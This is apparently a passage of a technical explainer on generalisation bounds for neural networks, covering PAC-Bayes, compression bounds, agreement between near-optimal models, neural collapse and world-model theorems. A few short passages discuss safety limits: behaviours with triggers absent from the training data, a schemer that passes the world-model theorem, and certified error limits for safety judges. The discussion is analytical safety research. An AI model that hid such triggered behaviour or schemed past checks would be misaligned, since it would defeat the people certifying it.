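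3. **Change from P to Q.** For any function f of the weights and any Q, E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]. This inequality involves no chance, so it holds for all Q at once.
4. **Combine the steps.** Setting f to n·kl(L̂(θ)‖L(θ)), and using the fact that kl is convex, gives

kl(E_Q[L̂(θ)] ‖ E_Q[L(θ)]) ≤ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n

The square-root form follows because kl(a‖b) is at least 2(a − b)².

Only step 2 depends on chance, through a single number. If that number is within its limit, the bound holds for every Q, including one chosen after a long search through the weights. Many other PAC-Bayes bounds exist, and *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (2021) shows that almost every type can be proved with one technique, based on the same change from P to Q.

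### From prior volume to a limit on error

Let p be the prior probability of the set of networks with zero training error. Take Q to be the prior restricted to that set, which is the distribution that Guess and Check samples. Inside the set, Q's density is 1/p times the prior's, so ln(Q(θ)/P(θ)) equals ln(1/p) everywhere and

KL(Q‖P) = ln(1/p)

When the training error is zero, kl(0‖b) is −ln(1 − b), and step 4 gives

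average true error ≤ 1 − exp(−(ln(1/p) + ln(2√n/δ)) / n)

Suppose p = 10^(−100), n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05. Then ln(1/p) is about 230.3 and the other logarithm is about 8.3. Their sum divided by n is 0.0239, so the average true error is at most about 2.4%. (The square-root form gives a weaker bound of 10.9%.) So the networks that fit the data can be a tiny fraction of the prior and still be very accurate on average.

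The bound's usefulness depends on how p compares with the probability of fitting the labels by chance. A two-class network that guessed at random would label all 10,000 examples correctly with probability 2^(−10,000), or about 10^(−3,010). At that value of p the limit is just over 50%, which is no better than guessing. Random labels lead to this result because the prior probabilities of the 2^n possible labellings sum to 1, so a typical labelling can't have a probability much greater than 2^(−n). Large networks can fit random labels, but the bound correctly doesn't guarantee that such a fit will generalise.

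An average can hide bad members. By Markov's inequality, at most a tenth of the fitting volume has an error above ten times the bound, or 24%. A more direct argument does much better for networks that fit perfectly. A network whose true error exceeds t gets n independent examples right with probability at most (1 − t)^n. With probability at least 1 − δ, the networks that fit the data despite such an error therefore have a total prior probability of at most

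(1 − t)^n / δ

For t = 2.4%, fixed in advance, this is about 0.006% of the fitting volume in the example.

The same formula limits the total volume of bad solutions, including those in regions nobody has found. Liu and colleagues trained a network that fitted all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images but got 44% of test images wrong. At 95% confidence, the networks that fit those images but have a true error above 40% fill at most about 10^(−11,091) of a prior fixed in advance. This is a share of the whole prior, so p, the share filled by all networks that fit, must be much larger than 10^(−11,091) for the bound to show that bad solutions are rare among them.

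Using the bound therefore requires estimating p or proving that it isn't too small. In *Generalization Bounds for Deep Learning*, Valle-Pérez and Louis (2020) estimated p using the wide-network approximation that Mingard and colleagues also used. Their p is the probability that a random network gives the right labels, so it includes all the symmetric copies of each solution. The resulting bounds tracked how test error changes with the dataset, the architecture and the number of examples. They apply to networks drawn by Guess and Check, and to trained networks only to the extent that training resembles Guess and Check.

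*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proves a lower limit on p. It assumes that some narrow "teacher" network labels the data perfectly and that each weight takes one of a fixed number of values. A larger random network reproduces the teacher if some of its weights match the teacher's and the connections from its surplus units have no effect. Suppose this requires 1,500 weights to have specific values, and each weight has 16 equally likely values. Then p is at least 16^(−1,500), so ln(1/p) is at most 4,159 nats however many other weights the network has. With 100,000 examples, the average error of the networks that fit them is at most about 4.1%.

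### What the Pythia estimate implies

For a language model, the volume estimated in the earlier section is far too small to give a useful guarantee. Scherlis and Belrose put the probability of the region around Pythia 31M at about 1 in 10^(3.6×10^8), which makes ln(1/p) about 8.3 × 10^8 nats. If Q is the prior restricted to that region and the loss is the share of next tokens that a model predicts wrongly, reducing the square-root term to 0.1 takes about 4 × 10^10 independent examples.

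Pythia models train on roughly 300 billion tokens, but neighbouring tokens in a text aren't independent. If the independent units were passages of 1,000 tokens, there would be 300 million of them, and the term would be about 1.2, or 120%. The bound would then be vacuous, because a limit above 100% rules nothing out.

This calculation probably overstates the KL divergence, because the volume estimator tends to underestimate volume. The result is almost 39 bits per weight, while computers often store a weight in 16 bits. A prior that gave every 16-bit setting of the weights the same probability would put the KL divergence for one exact network at about 3.4 × 10^8 nats, less than half as much. A bound based on the size of the file that stores a network can therefore be tighter than one based on an estimate of the volume around it.

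### Bounds for real networks

In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) obtained what they believe were the first non-vacuous bounds for trained networks with more weights than examples. Older bounds based on network size were already vacuous on MNIST with 72 units in the first layer.

They chose a normal distribution for Q, with its own mean and standard deviation for each weight. Its cost depends on how precisely the weights have to be set. If a weight's prior has standard deviation 1, and Q shifts its mean by m and has standard deviation s, the cost is

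½(s² + m² − 1 − ln s²)

With no shift, a weight that must be accurate to s = 0.01 adds 4.1 nats to the KL divergence, and one with s = 0.9 adds 0.01. For a million weights, 50,000 examples and no training errors, the bound on the error rate is practically 100% if every weight has s = 0.01 and about 19% if every weight has s = 0.9. Dziugaite and Roy started from a trained network and ran gradient descent on the bound, which widened Q wherever that barely raised the training error. Their guarantee covers a network that draws fresh weights from Q for every prediction.

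Compression bounds cover a single network. If a code describes the network in b bits, a suitable prior gives it a probability of about 2^(−b), so the KL term is about b·ln 2. A network that fits 50,000 examples perfectly and compresses to 8,000 bits has a true error of at most about 10.5%. Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, applied this to a compressed image classifier. Their bound was only slightly below the 99.9% error of random guessing among 1,000 classes, so a non-vacuous bound may still be very weak.

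Language models raise the problem of independence again. Lotfi and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, treated whole documents as the independent examples and trained models in a highly compressible form. A second paper from 2024, *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, used martingale theory, which doesn't require successive tokens to be independent, but its guarantee is narrower. It covers the prediction of a freshly drawn next token after the contexts in the training text, not performance on new documents.

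*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale* (Finzi et al., 2025) refined this approach by accounting for how much the loss varies. When data and model size grow in proportion, the number of weights per token stays constant, but the variation in the loss and the error from quantisation (storing weights in fewer bits) both shrink. The paper's upper bound on the gap between training and true loss therefore falls as models get larger.

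Fine-tuning is easier to certify because the prior can include the pretrained model. Only the change to its weights then adds to the bound's complexity penalty, provided that the pretrained model doesn't depend on the examples used for the bound. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) studied models that train on tasks with automatically checkable answers in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. They first trained a "teacher" without tight limits on its size, then trained a "student" with very few adjustable numbers to imitate it, and quantised those numbers. This works because the penalty depends only on the final description, not on how much searching it took to find it.

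*Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (Lamb, Torr and Rudner, 2026) gives upper limits on the error of judges, which are models that classify other models' responses as safe or unsafe. In one 32-layer judge, the compressed change needed 64 bits for its values and 512 bits for the scales used to decode them, one scale per layer. Sharing a single scale across the layers reduced the total from 576 bits to 80. By the paper's formula, if a judge had 10% error on 5,000 training examples, the upper limit on its error for new examples would be about 26% with 576 bits and 16% with 80.

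Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, bound a network's error without changing the network. They train a simpler surrogate that has a good error bound, then compare its predictions with the original network's on fresh unlabelled inputs. Whenever the original is wrong, either the surrogate is wrong too or the two disagree. If the surrogate's error is at most 5% and the rate of disagreement is at most 3%, the original's error is at most 8%.

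| Work | What the guarantee covers | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | A random draw of weights for each prediction | Error of at most 16–22% on two-class MNIST, against about 3% from held-out data |
| Zhou and colleagues | A compressed copy | Error of at most 96.5% on ImageNet |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Compressed language models | Non-vacuous limits on next-token loss |
| Finzi and colleagues | Quantised copies of language models | A limit on the gap that falls with scale |
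| Zhu and colleagues | The compressed student, not the teacher | Guaranteed accuracy within 6–11% of the fine-tuned models' |
| Lamb and colleagues | The quantised judge, as deployed | Non-vacuous limits for five models on four benchmarks |
| Bazinet and colleagues | The original network | Non-vacuous limits for image and text classifiers |

*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (Than and Phan, 2025) also claims a guarantee for unmodified networks, using a method outside PAC-Bayes. Than and Phan divide the input space into regions and count the training examples in each. For one large image classifier with a validation error of 20%, they report an error limit of 30%. Their computable bound adds an allowance to the training error, but this allowance depends on the counts and not on the network. A wide enough network can fit every training example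 and be wrong almost everywhere else, and it would receive the same allowance, so the theorem seems to need a further condition. Bazinet and colleagues describe its guarantees as vacuous.

Held-out data still give tighter limits on a single network's error. With 10,000 labelled examples that were not used in training, the allowance added to the measured error rate is about 1.2 percentage points at 95% confidence. *Calibrating your confidence requires thinking of all the ways you could be wrong* (2026) also describes the best bounds for neural networks as significantly weaker than held-out estimates. But PAC-Bayes bounds allow every labelled example to be used for training, which helps when labels are scarce, and they can cover a whole region of solutions.

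### Sensitivity to the prior

A PAC-Bayes bound holds for any prior that doesn't depend on the data, but a poorly chosen prior can make it useless, and so can rescaling the units of a ReLU network. Under a prior with standard deviation 1, rescaling the one-unit network from a = w = 1 to a = 100 and w = 0.01 raises the mean's contribution to the KL term from 1 nat to 5,000.

Rouchouse, Gonon and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds*, searched for the rescaling that minimizes the KL term. This typically reduced the term by a factor of about four and halved the bound, making some vacuous bounds non-vacuous. They also proved that comparing Q and P in a representation that ignores rescaling never increases the KL term, but the term is generally intractable to compute in that form.

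Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, found a similar sensitivity when choosing a text prompt for a fixed language model. Their prior was the probability a language model assigned to the prompt's wording. For one handwritten prompt for detecting hate speech, the negative log-probability was 39.6 nats without context and 26.9 nats when the model providing the prior first read a description of the task. At equal sample sizes, the upper bound on the error fell from 82% to 64%, partly because the measured training error was lower. The test error was 14.5% in both cases.

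A prior may depend on some data if the bound uses only other examples. The same rule applies to pretrained models, so if the pretraining data included the labelled examples used for the bound, the prior would no longer be independent of them and the guarantee would not hold.

### Nagarajan and Kolter's objection

In *Uniform Convergence May Be Unable to Explain Generalization in Deep Learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) argue that a broad class of bounds can't explain why trained networks generalise. These bounds limit the gap between training and true error, in both directions, for every network in some set. The objection applies even if the set contains only networks that training is likely to produce.

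In one of Nagarajan and Kolter's examples, a network learns to tell which of two spheres a point lies on. The spheres are in 1,000 dimensions and share a centre, with radii of 1 and 1.1. The network classifies nearly all new points correctly. Nagarajan and Kolter then move each training point straight across to the other sphere and change its label to match. The resulting set is as likely to be drawn for training as the original, but the network misclassifies nearly all of it.

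A uniform bound must hold for nearly all training sets, so it must also hold for this network on the altered set. The network's error on that set is almost 100%, while its true error is close to zero, so the bound must allow a gap of almost 100 percentage points. Nagarajan and Kolter extended the argument to PAC-Bayes bounds converted to cover one deterministic network. They also found that some earlier bounds grow with the number of training examples, even though the true error falls.

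The objection doesn't affect bounds that apply only to networks with zero training error, because the network in the example doesn't fit the altered set. *On Uniform Convergence and Low-Norm Interpolation Learning* (Zhou, Sutherland and Srebro, 2020) shows that bounds restricted in this way can explain generalisation in a linear problem where ordinary uniform bounds fail. The prior-volume calculation above has the same restriction and limits error in only one direction.

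*In Defense of Uniform Convergence* (Negrea, Dziugaite and Roy, 2020) gives a different reply, applying a uniform bound to a related predictor and separately bounding the difference between that predictor's error and the original's. Bazinet and colleagues use their surrogates in the same way. Both replies show that useful bounds remain possible, but neither gives a tight bound for large networks trained in the ordinary way.

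### What a low average error permits

Even a tight bound limits only the average error over inputs from the training distribution. An error limit of 2.4% allows a harmful output on one input in a million. To lower the limit to one in a million with p = 10^(−100), the networks would have to fit about 240 million independent examples without error. No number of examples from that distribution would rule out a behaviour whose trigger never occurs in it.

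Deployment can also change that distribution. Lamb and colleagues' certificate holds only if the prompts, and the model whose responses the judge checks, stay the same after certification. Updating that model or its system prompt therefore requires a new certificate.

The loss in the theorem can differ from the one that training minimised. It could be 1 when a network shows some unwanted behaviour and 0 otherwise, and the theorem would then bound how often networks drawn from Q show that behaviour. But this requires a reliable test for the behaviour on each training example. The bound also applies to an average over Q, so a small enough part of Q's volume could contain networks that show the behaviour on every input.

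A low error bound doesn't show how a network reaches its answers either. The skin-lesion classifier that relied on surgeons' ink marks could have a low true error on photographs from the same clinics, and therefore a low bound, and so could a classifier that recognised the lesions themselves. The theorem uses only their errors and the prior, so it can't be used to distinguish them if they make the same predictions on that distribution.

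## Proving a claim for every near-optimal network at once

A PAC-Bayes bound limits only the average error of many networks, so a few of them can be much worse. Some claims hold for every near-optimal network, and the simplest can be proved with a few lines of algebra on the loss.

### How far two good models can disagree

Suppose two models, f₁ and f₂, predict a number y from an input x. Write MSE(f) for a model's true loss under squared error, and let f̄ be the model that averages their two outputs. Expanding the squares gives

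E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²] = 2·MSE(f₁) + 2·MSE(f₂) − 4·MSE(f̄)

Eaton, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Model Agreement via Anchoring*, use this identity to bound how much independently trained models can disagree. The bound doesn't require building the averaged model, because that model's loss can't be lower than that of the ideal predictor, which outputs the average y for each x. So if both models have a true loss within ε of the ideal predictor's, their expected squared difference is at most 4ε.

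For example, suppose y is 1 with probability 0.7 and 0 otherwise, whatever the input. The ideal prediction is 0.7, with a loss of 0.21. A model that always outputs 0.6 and one that always outputs 0.8 each have a loss of 0.22, so ε is 0.01. The squared difference between their outputs is 0.04, exactly the limit. Neither model predicts y accurately, but they must still agree closely because the limit depends only on the loss above the unavoidable 0.21.

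By Markov's inequality, the probability that two such models differ by at least d on a random input is at most 4ε/d². For ε = 0.001 and d = 1, this bound is 0.4%.

A similar bound holds for cross-entropy. A model's cross-entropy exceeds the ideal predictor's by the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to the model's. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of answers. By Pinsker's inequality, its square is at most half the KL divergence. If a model's excess cross-entropy is at most ε nats, its average squared distance from the true probabilities is therefore at most ε/2. Two such models have an average squared distance from each other of at most 2ε, since (s + t)² ≤ 2s² + 2t², so they differ by at least d on inputs with a total probability of at most 2ε/d².

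| Excess loss ε | Squared error: outputs differ by at least 1 | Cross-entropy: probabilities differ by at least 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | at most 0.04% of inputs | at most 0.08% |
| 0.001 | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| 0.01 | 4% | 8% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 80% |

Both bounds require the true loss. The same algebra applied to the training loss limits disagreement only on the training inputs, so the two-unit network can fit its one example perfectly and still give any output at x = −1.

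These bounds also require knowing the ideal predictor's loss, which is usually unknown. Text is partly unpredictable, and nobody knows how much of a language model's loss is unavoidable. If two models each have a cross-entropy of 2 nats per token and we know nothing else, ε could be as large as 2, which makes the bound useless.

Eaton and colleagues have a second version that avoids the ideal predictor. Two ReLU networks with n hidden units each can run side by side, so their average is a network with 2n hidden units. Let R_n be the lowest true loss that any ReLU network with n hidden units can reach or approach. If f₁ and f₂ have n hidden units and a loss within ε of R_n, then

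E[(f₁(x) − f₂(x))²] ≤ 4(R_n − R_2n + ε)

Near-optimal networks of the same size must therefore make similar predictions if doubling that size would barely lower the best loss. When the targets lie between 0 and 1, repeated doubling can lower the best loss by α at most about 1/α times. So for some size up to 2^(1/α) units, doubling lowers the best loss by at most α, but when α = 0.01 this upper limit is about 10^30 units.

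Eaton and colleagues expect real networks to do much better, because in practice the excess loss tends to fall as n^(−γ), where n is the network's size and γ is typically between 0.05 and 0.5 for large networks. The improvement depends heavily on γ. Reducing the excess loss tenfold takes 100 times as many units if γ is 0.5, and 10^20 times as many if it is 0.05.

Training networks of increasing size to see where the curve of R_n flattens is a sensible way to choose a size, but it doesn't prove agreement. Training gives only upper limits on R_n and R_2n, so if it misses a much better network with 2n units, the curve looks flatter than it is.

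### Agreement on most inputs, but not on any particular one

The bound covers every pair of near-optimal models, but different pairs can disagree on different inputs. For example, raising the ideal predictor's output by 1 on a region with 0.1% of the probability gives a model with an excess loss of exactly 0.001. Any two such models agree on at least 99.8% of inputs, but if the architecture is flexible enough to put that region anywhere, there may be no input on which all of them agree.

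So the loss here guarantees that each model's output is within 1 of the ideal predictor's on at least 99.9% of inputs, but it doesn't determine the prediction on any individual input.

A near-optimal average loss barely limits what a model can output on rare inputs. The outputs of two models with ε = 0.001 could differ by about 63 on a set of inputs with a total probability of one in a million. If a language model gave the right next token a probability of two in a billion in one context out of a million, its average loss would rise by at most about 0.00002 nats.

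When the distribution of inputs changes, the bound weakens in proportion to how much more common some inputs become. If no input becomes more than ten times as likely, the 0.4% limit rises to 4%. If the new distribution includes inputs that never occurred before, there is no limit on how often the models disagree.

### Optima that share the same geometry

Theorems about a network's internal features need stronger premises. Researchers often observe a pattern called neural collapse late in the training of image classifiers. The features of an image are the outputs of the layer just before the last. In neural collapse, the features of all training images in a class converge to a single point. The class points are equally far from their common centre, and the angles between them, measured at that centre, are as large as possible. These angles are 120° with three classes and about 96° with ten.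 The last layer's weight vector for each class points in the direction from the centre to that class's point.

*A Geometric Analysis of Neural Collapse with Unconstrained Features* (Zhu, Ding and colleagues, 2021) proves that every global minimum of a simplified model has this geometry. The model leaves out everything before the last layer and treats each training example's features as free variables. The loss is cross-entropy plus a penalty on large features and weights.

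One part of the proof holds the last layer fixed. Choosing the features h for any example in a class is then the same problem, minimising the cross-entropy plus a multiple of ‖h‖². This problem is strictly convex, so it has exactly one solution, and all examples in the class must have the same features. The full theorem also determines the arrangement of the classes, up to rotation, if the classes are equally large and the features have more dimensions than there are classes. It also shows that every local minimum of the loss is a global minimum.

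Since all the optima share this geometry, engineers can build it into a network before training. Zhu and colleagues fixed the last layer of a ResNet-18 this way and reduced the number of feature dimensions to the number of classes. This cut memory use by more than 20% without reducing test accuracy.

But we can't learn much about how a network handles new inputs from a model that has no inputs. The theorem gives the same geometry whether the training labels are correct or random, and it doesn't determine where the features of a new image will be.

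In *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers*, Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2025) remove part of the simplification by proving that the global optima of these full networks are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation improves with depth. The result applies only to global optima, and nobody has a practical way to certify that a large trained network is at one. A positive tolerance also allows exceptions, because a single misplaced image among 50,000 training images, with a loss of 10 nats, adds only 0.0002 to the average loss.

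*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) examines how much can change between "optimal" and "nearly optimal" models. It considers models that give answer y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the network's internal representation of the input x and g(y) is a vector for the answer. Many classifiers and language models have this form. If two such models give identical probabilities on every input, and the vectors of one of them span the whole representation space, then an invertible linear map turns one model's representations into the other's.

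Nielsen and colleagues construct pairs of models that assign nearly identical probabilities, with cross-entropy as close to zero as desired, but whose representations are far from linearly related. They do this by making the answer vectors longer. If the right answer's score exceeds the runner-up's by ρ/2, where ρ is the length of these vectors, the right answer is e^(ρ/2) times as likely. That is about 150 times for ρ = 10 and nearly 500 million times for ρ = 40. The two models can rank different wrong answers second, but as ρ grows, this difference has almost no effect on the loss, while the representations stay just as different.

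The size penalty in Zhu and colleagues' model keeps the vectors from growing without limit, so the two theorems are compatible. Nielsen and colleagues found that some CIFAR-10 classifiers with similarly good performance had substantially different representations. In experiments on artificial data, wider networks had more similar representations, which suggests that width may help even where the loss alone doesn't guarantee similarity.

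### Agents that must encode a model of their world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) assumes that an agent is competent at many goals. The agent's environment has a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and taking a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. A goal is a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching state A and then state B, or a choice between several such sequences. For every goal, the agent's probability of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the highest possible.

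They prove that the choices of any such agent determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The proof relies on which alternative an agent pursues when given an either-or goal. For example, the agent might have to try an action 100 times, committing at the start to either succeeding at most k times or succeeding more than k times. A competent agent picks the likelier alternative. If its choice switches when k reaches about 30, the action must succeed about 30% of the time. The theorem doesn't depend on how the agent was built or trained.

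With n = 101 and δ = 0, the error for a transition with probability ½ is at most about 0.07. For a transition with probability 0.001, the limit is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability. An agent can therefore satisfy the premise while containing very little information about rare events.

Weaker assumptions about what an agent can do support weaker conclusions about what it must have learned. Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals that its next action must achieve, its choices need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. They also compare their theorem with a 2024 result by Richens and Everitt, which shows that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Competence at many goals in an unchanging environment doesn't require a causal model. If two features of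 the state are correlated, an agent can plan well from the transition probabilities without knowing which feature causes the other.

A low training loss doesn't guarantee these premises, because the theorem requires competence at every goal in a set, while the loss is an average over examples. Even if the loss did measure success at goals, an average shortfall of 0.1% over a million goals could mean total failure at a thousand of them. The proof uses only a small collection of goals, so someone could test an agent on those directly, but the conclusion would then apply to that agent, not to every network with an equally low loss.

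The theorem's conclusion may hold even for agents that violate its premise. Richens and colleagues trained agents in a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, and these agents failed completely at some goals. A simplified version of their method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank as the agents became able to handle longer goals. *General agents contain world models* covers only environments the agent can fully observe, but *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to partly hidden environments and to less general agents.

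A theorem that an agent "contains a model" can prove less than its wording suggests. Richens and colleagues make this criticism of the good regulator theorem of 1970, an influential attempt to prove that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. The "model" in that theorem is only a deterministic rule for choosing actions, which could choose the same action in every state. Richens and colleagues prove a more substantial result, but they caution that it doesn't show that an agent uses the encoded model for planning. A schemer and a system with the intended goals could both satisfy their theorem, since both would need to predict the effects of their actions.

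### Searching for a counterexample

To look for a near-optimal network that lacks some behaviour, choose a number φ(θ) that measures the departure from the behaviour, and then solve

maximise φ(θ) subject to L̂(θ) ≤ L̂* + ε

For simple models, this can settle whether all near-optimal models share the behaviour or only some do. Fisher and colleagues measured how much a model relies on an input variable by shuffling that variable's values among the examples and dividing the new loss by the old one. They looked for the smallest and largest reliance among all near-optimal models. For linear models with squared error, both losses are quadratic in the weights, so a computer can find these extremes. If the smallest reliance is well above 1, every near-optimal linear model uses the variable.

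Marx, Calmon and Ustun studied changed predictions in 2020. Given a baseline classifier, they defined two quantities, which Hsu and Calmon describe as follows:

- **Ambiguity** is the share of examples on which at least one near-optimal classifier disagrees with the baseline.
- **Discrepancy** is the largest share of predictions that would change if we replaced the baseline with a single near-optimal classifier.

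Discrepancy and ambiguity can be very different. If every near-optimal classifier gets at most 1% of the examples wrong, any two disagree on at most 2% of them, so discrepancy is at most 2%. Ambiguity can still be 100% if the errors can fall on any example. The agreement bound likewise limits how much any two models disagree, but not the number of inputs on which some pair disagrees.

For linear classifiers, Marx and colleagues computed both quantities by mixed-integer programming, which can represent each example's outcome as a yes-or-no variable. Like TreeFARMS, the solver discards whole groups of candidates at once, and it also keeps an upper limit on what the remaining groups could achieve. A search that runs out of time therefore still gives a range for the discrepancy. If the best classifier found so far changes 12% of the predictions and the upper limit is 15%, the true discrepancy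 is between 12% and 15%.

Laberge and colleagues find their consensus rankings of inputs in a similar way, for additive regression, kernel ridge regression and random forests. If near-optimal models disagree about the order of two inputs, they leave that pair unranked. They prove that averaging over the models, as other researchers do, preserves every ranking they keep. Averaging can also add rankings that some near-optimal models reject.

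For deep networks, Hsu and Calmon start with a trained network and pick an input and a class. They change the weights in the direction that raises the network's score for that class, and stop when the loss reaches the limit. Repeating this for each class gives a set of near-optimal networks whose predictions for the chosen input differ by as much as this search can find.

On data about income, reoffending and school results, and on CIFAR-10, this search revealed more disagreement than training 100 networks from different random starts, because it concentrates on one prediction at a time instead of varying everything a little. It takes a lot of computation, since each input needs its own set of searches, and Hsu and Calmon caution that it still underestimates the disagreement.

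Anyone can check a successful search by computing the network's loss and φ. A failed search of this kind proves nothing, because it can get stuck, as a local search in the two-unit network can at f(−1) = 0 while solutions elsewhere give other values.

Another option is to reverse the search by forbidding the behaviour and minimising the loss. If the loss stays above L̂* + ε, either every near-optimal network has the behaviour or training has missed one that doesn't. Telling these apart requires a lower bound on the loss of every network without the behaviour. Mixed-integer programming can supply such bounds for linear classifiers, but no known method gives useful ones for deep networks of practical size.

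### Making a behaviour forced

It may be easier to change the problem so that every solution must have a certain behaviour than to prove that every solution already has it. In the two-unit network, adding one training example with target 0 at x = −1 ensures that every perfect solution has f(−1) = 0.

In this example, f(1) and f(−1) also determine the rest of the function. The network has no biases, so f(x) = x·f(1) for positive x and f(x) = |x|·f(−1) for negative x. Infinitely many weight settings are perfect solutions, and all of them therefore compute max(0, x). With a small tolerance, the guarantee is looser far from the data. At ε = 0.001, f(−1) can be anywhere between about −0.045 and 0.045, so f(−1000) can be anywhere between about −45 and 45.

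Two examples are enough here because the architecture is so limited. Cooper's result implies that in a very wide network, an extra example fixes the output only at that input. No finite amount of data can therefore guarantee a behaviour on every possible input.

Another option is to penalise the unwanted behaviour. Let φ(θ) ≥ 0 measure how much of it a network shows, and add λφ(θ) to the training loss. Suppose some network with φ = 0 has a training loss within η of L̂*. The lowest combined loss is then at most L̂* + η, and no network's training loss is below L̂*. Every network whose combined loss is within ε of the lowest must therefore satisfy

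φ(θ) ≤ (η + ε)/λ

For η = ε = 0.01 and λ = 10, this limit is 0.002. If φ is the share of 1,000 test prompts on which a language model gives a forbidden answer, every near-optimal model gives forbidden answers on at most two of those prompts. Setting λ above 20 lowers the limit below 0.001, so no near-optimal model gives a forbidden answer on any of them. But the guarantee covers only those 1,000 prompts, and it depends on a reliable way to recognise a forbidden answer.

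Restricting the architecture can guarantee a property for every input. If all the weights that multiply inputs or hidden outputs are non-negative and the activation functions never decrease, raising an input can never lower the output. A lender could use such a network to guarantee that a higher income never reduces an applicant's score. The guarantee holds for every allowed setting of the weights, including every near-optimal one, so nobody needs to search the near-optimal set or know the lowest loss.

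A restriction can also exclude the right answer. Requiring w₁ and w₂ to be non-negative in the two-unit network forces f(−1) = 0, even if there is no data at x = −1. If the correct output there is 1, training cannot produce it.
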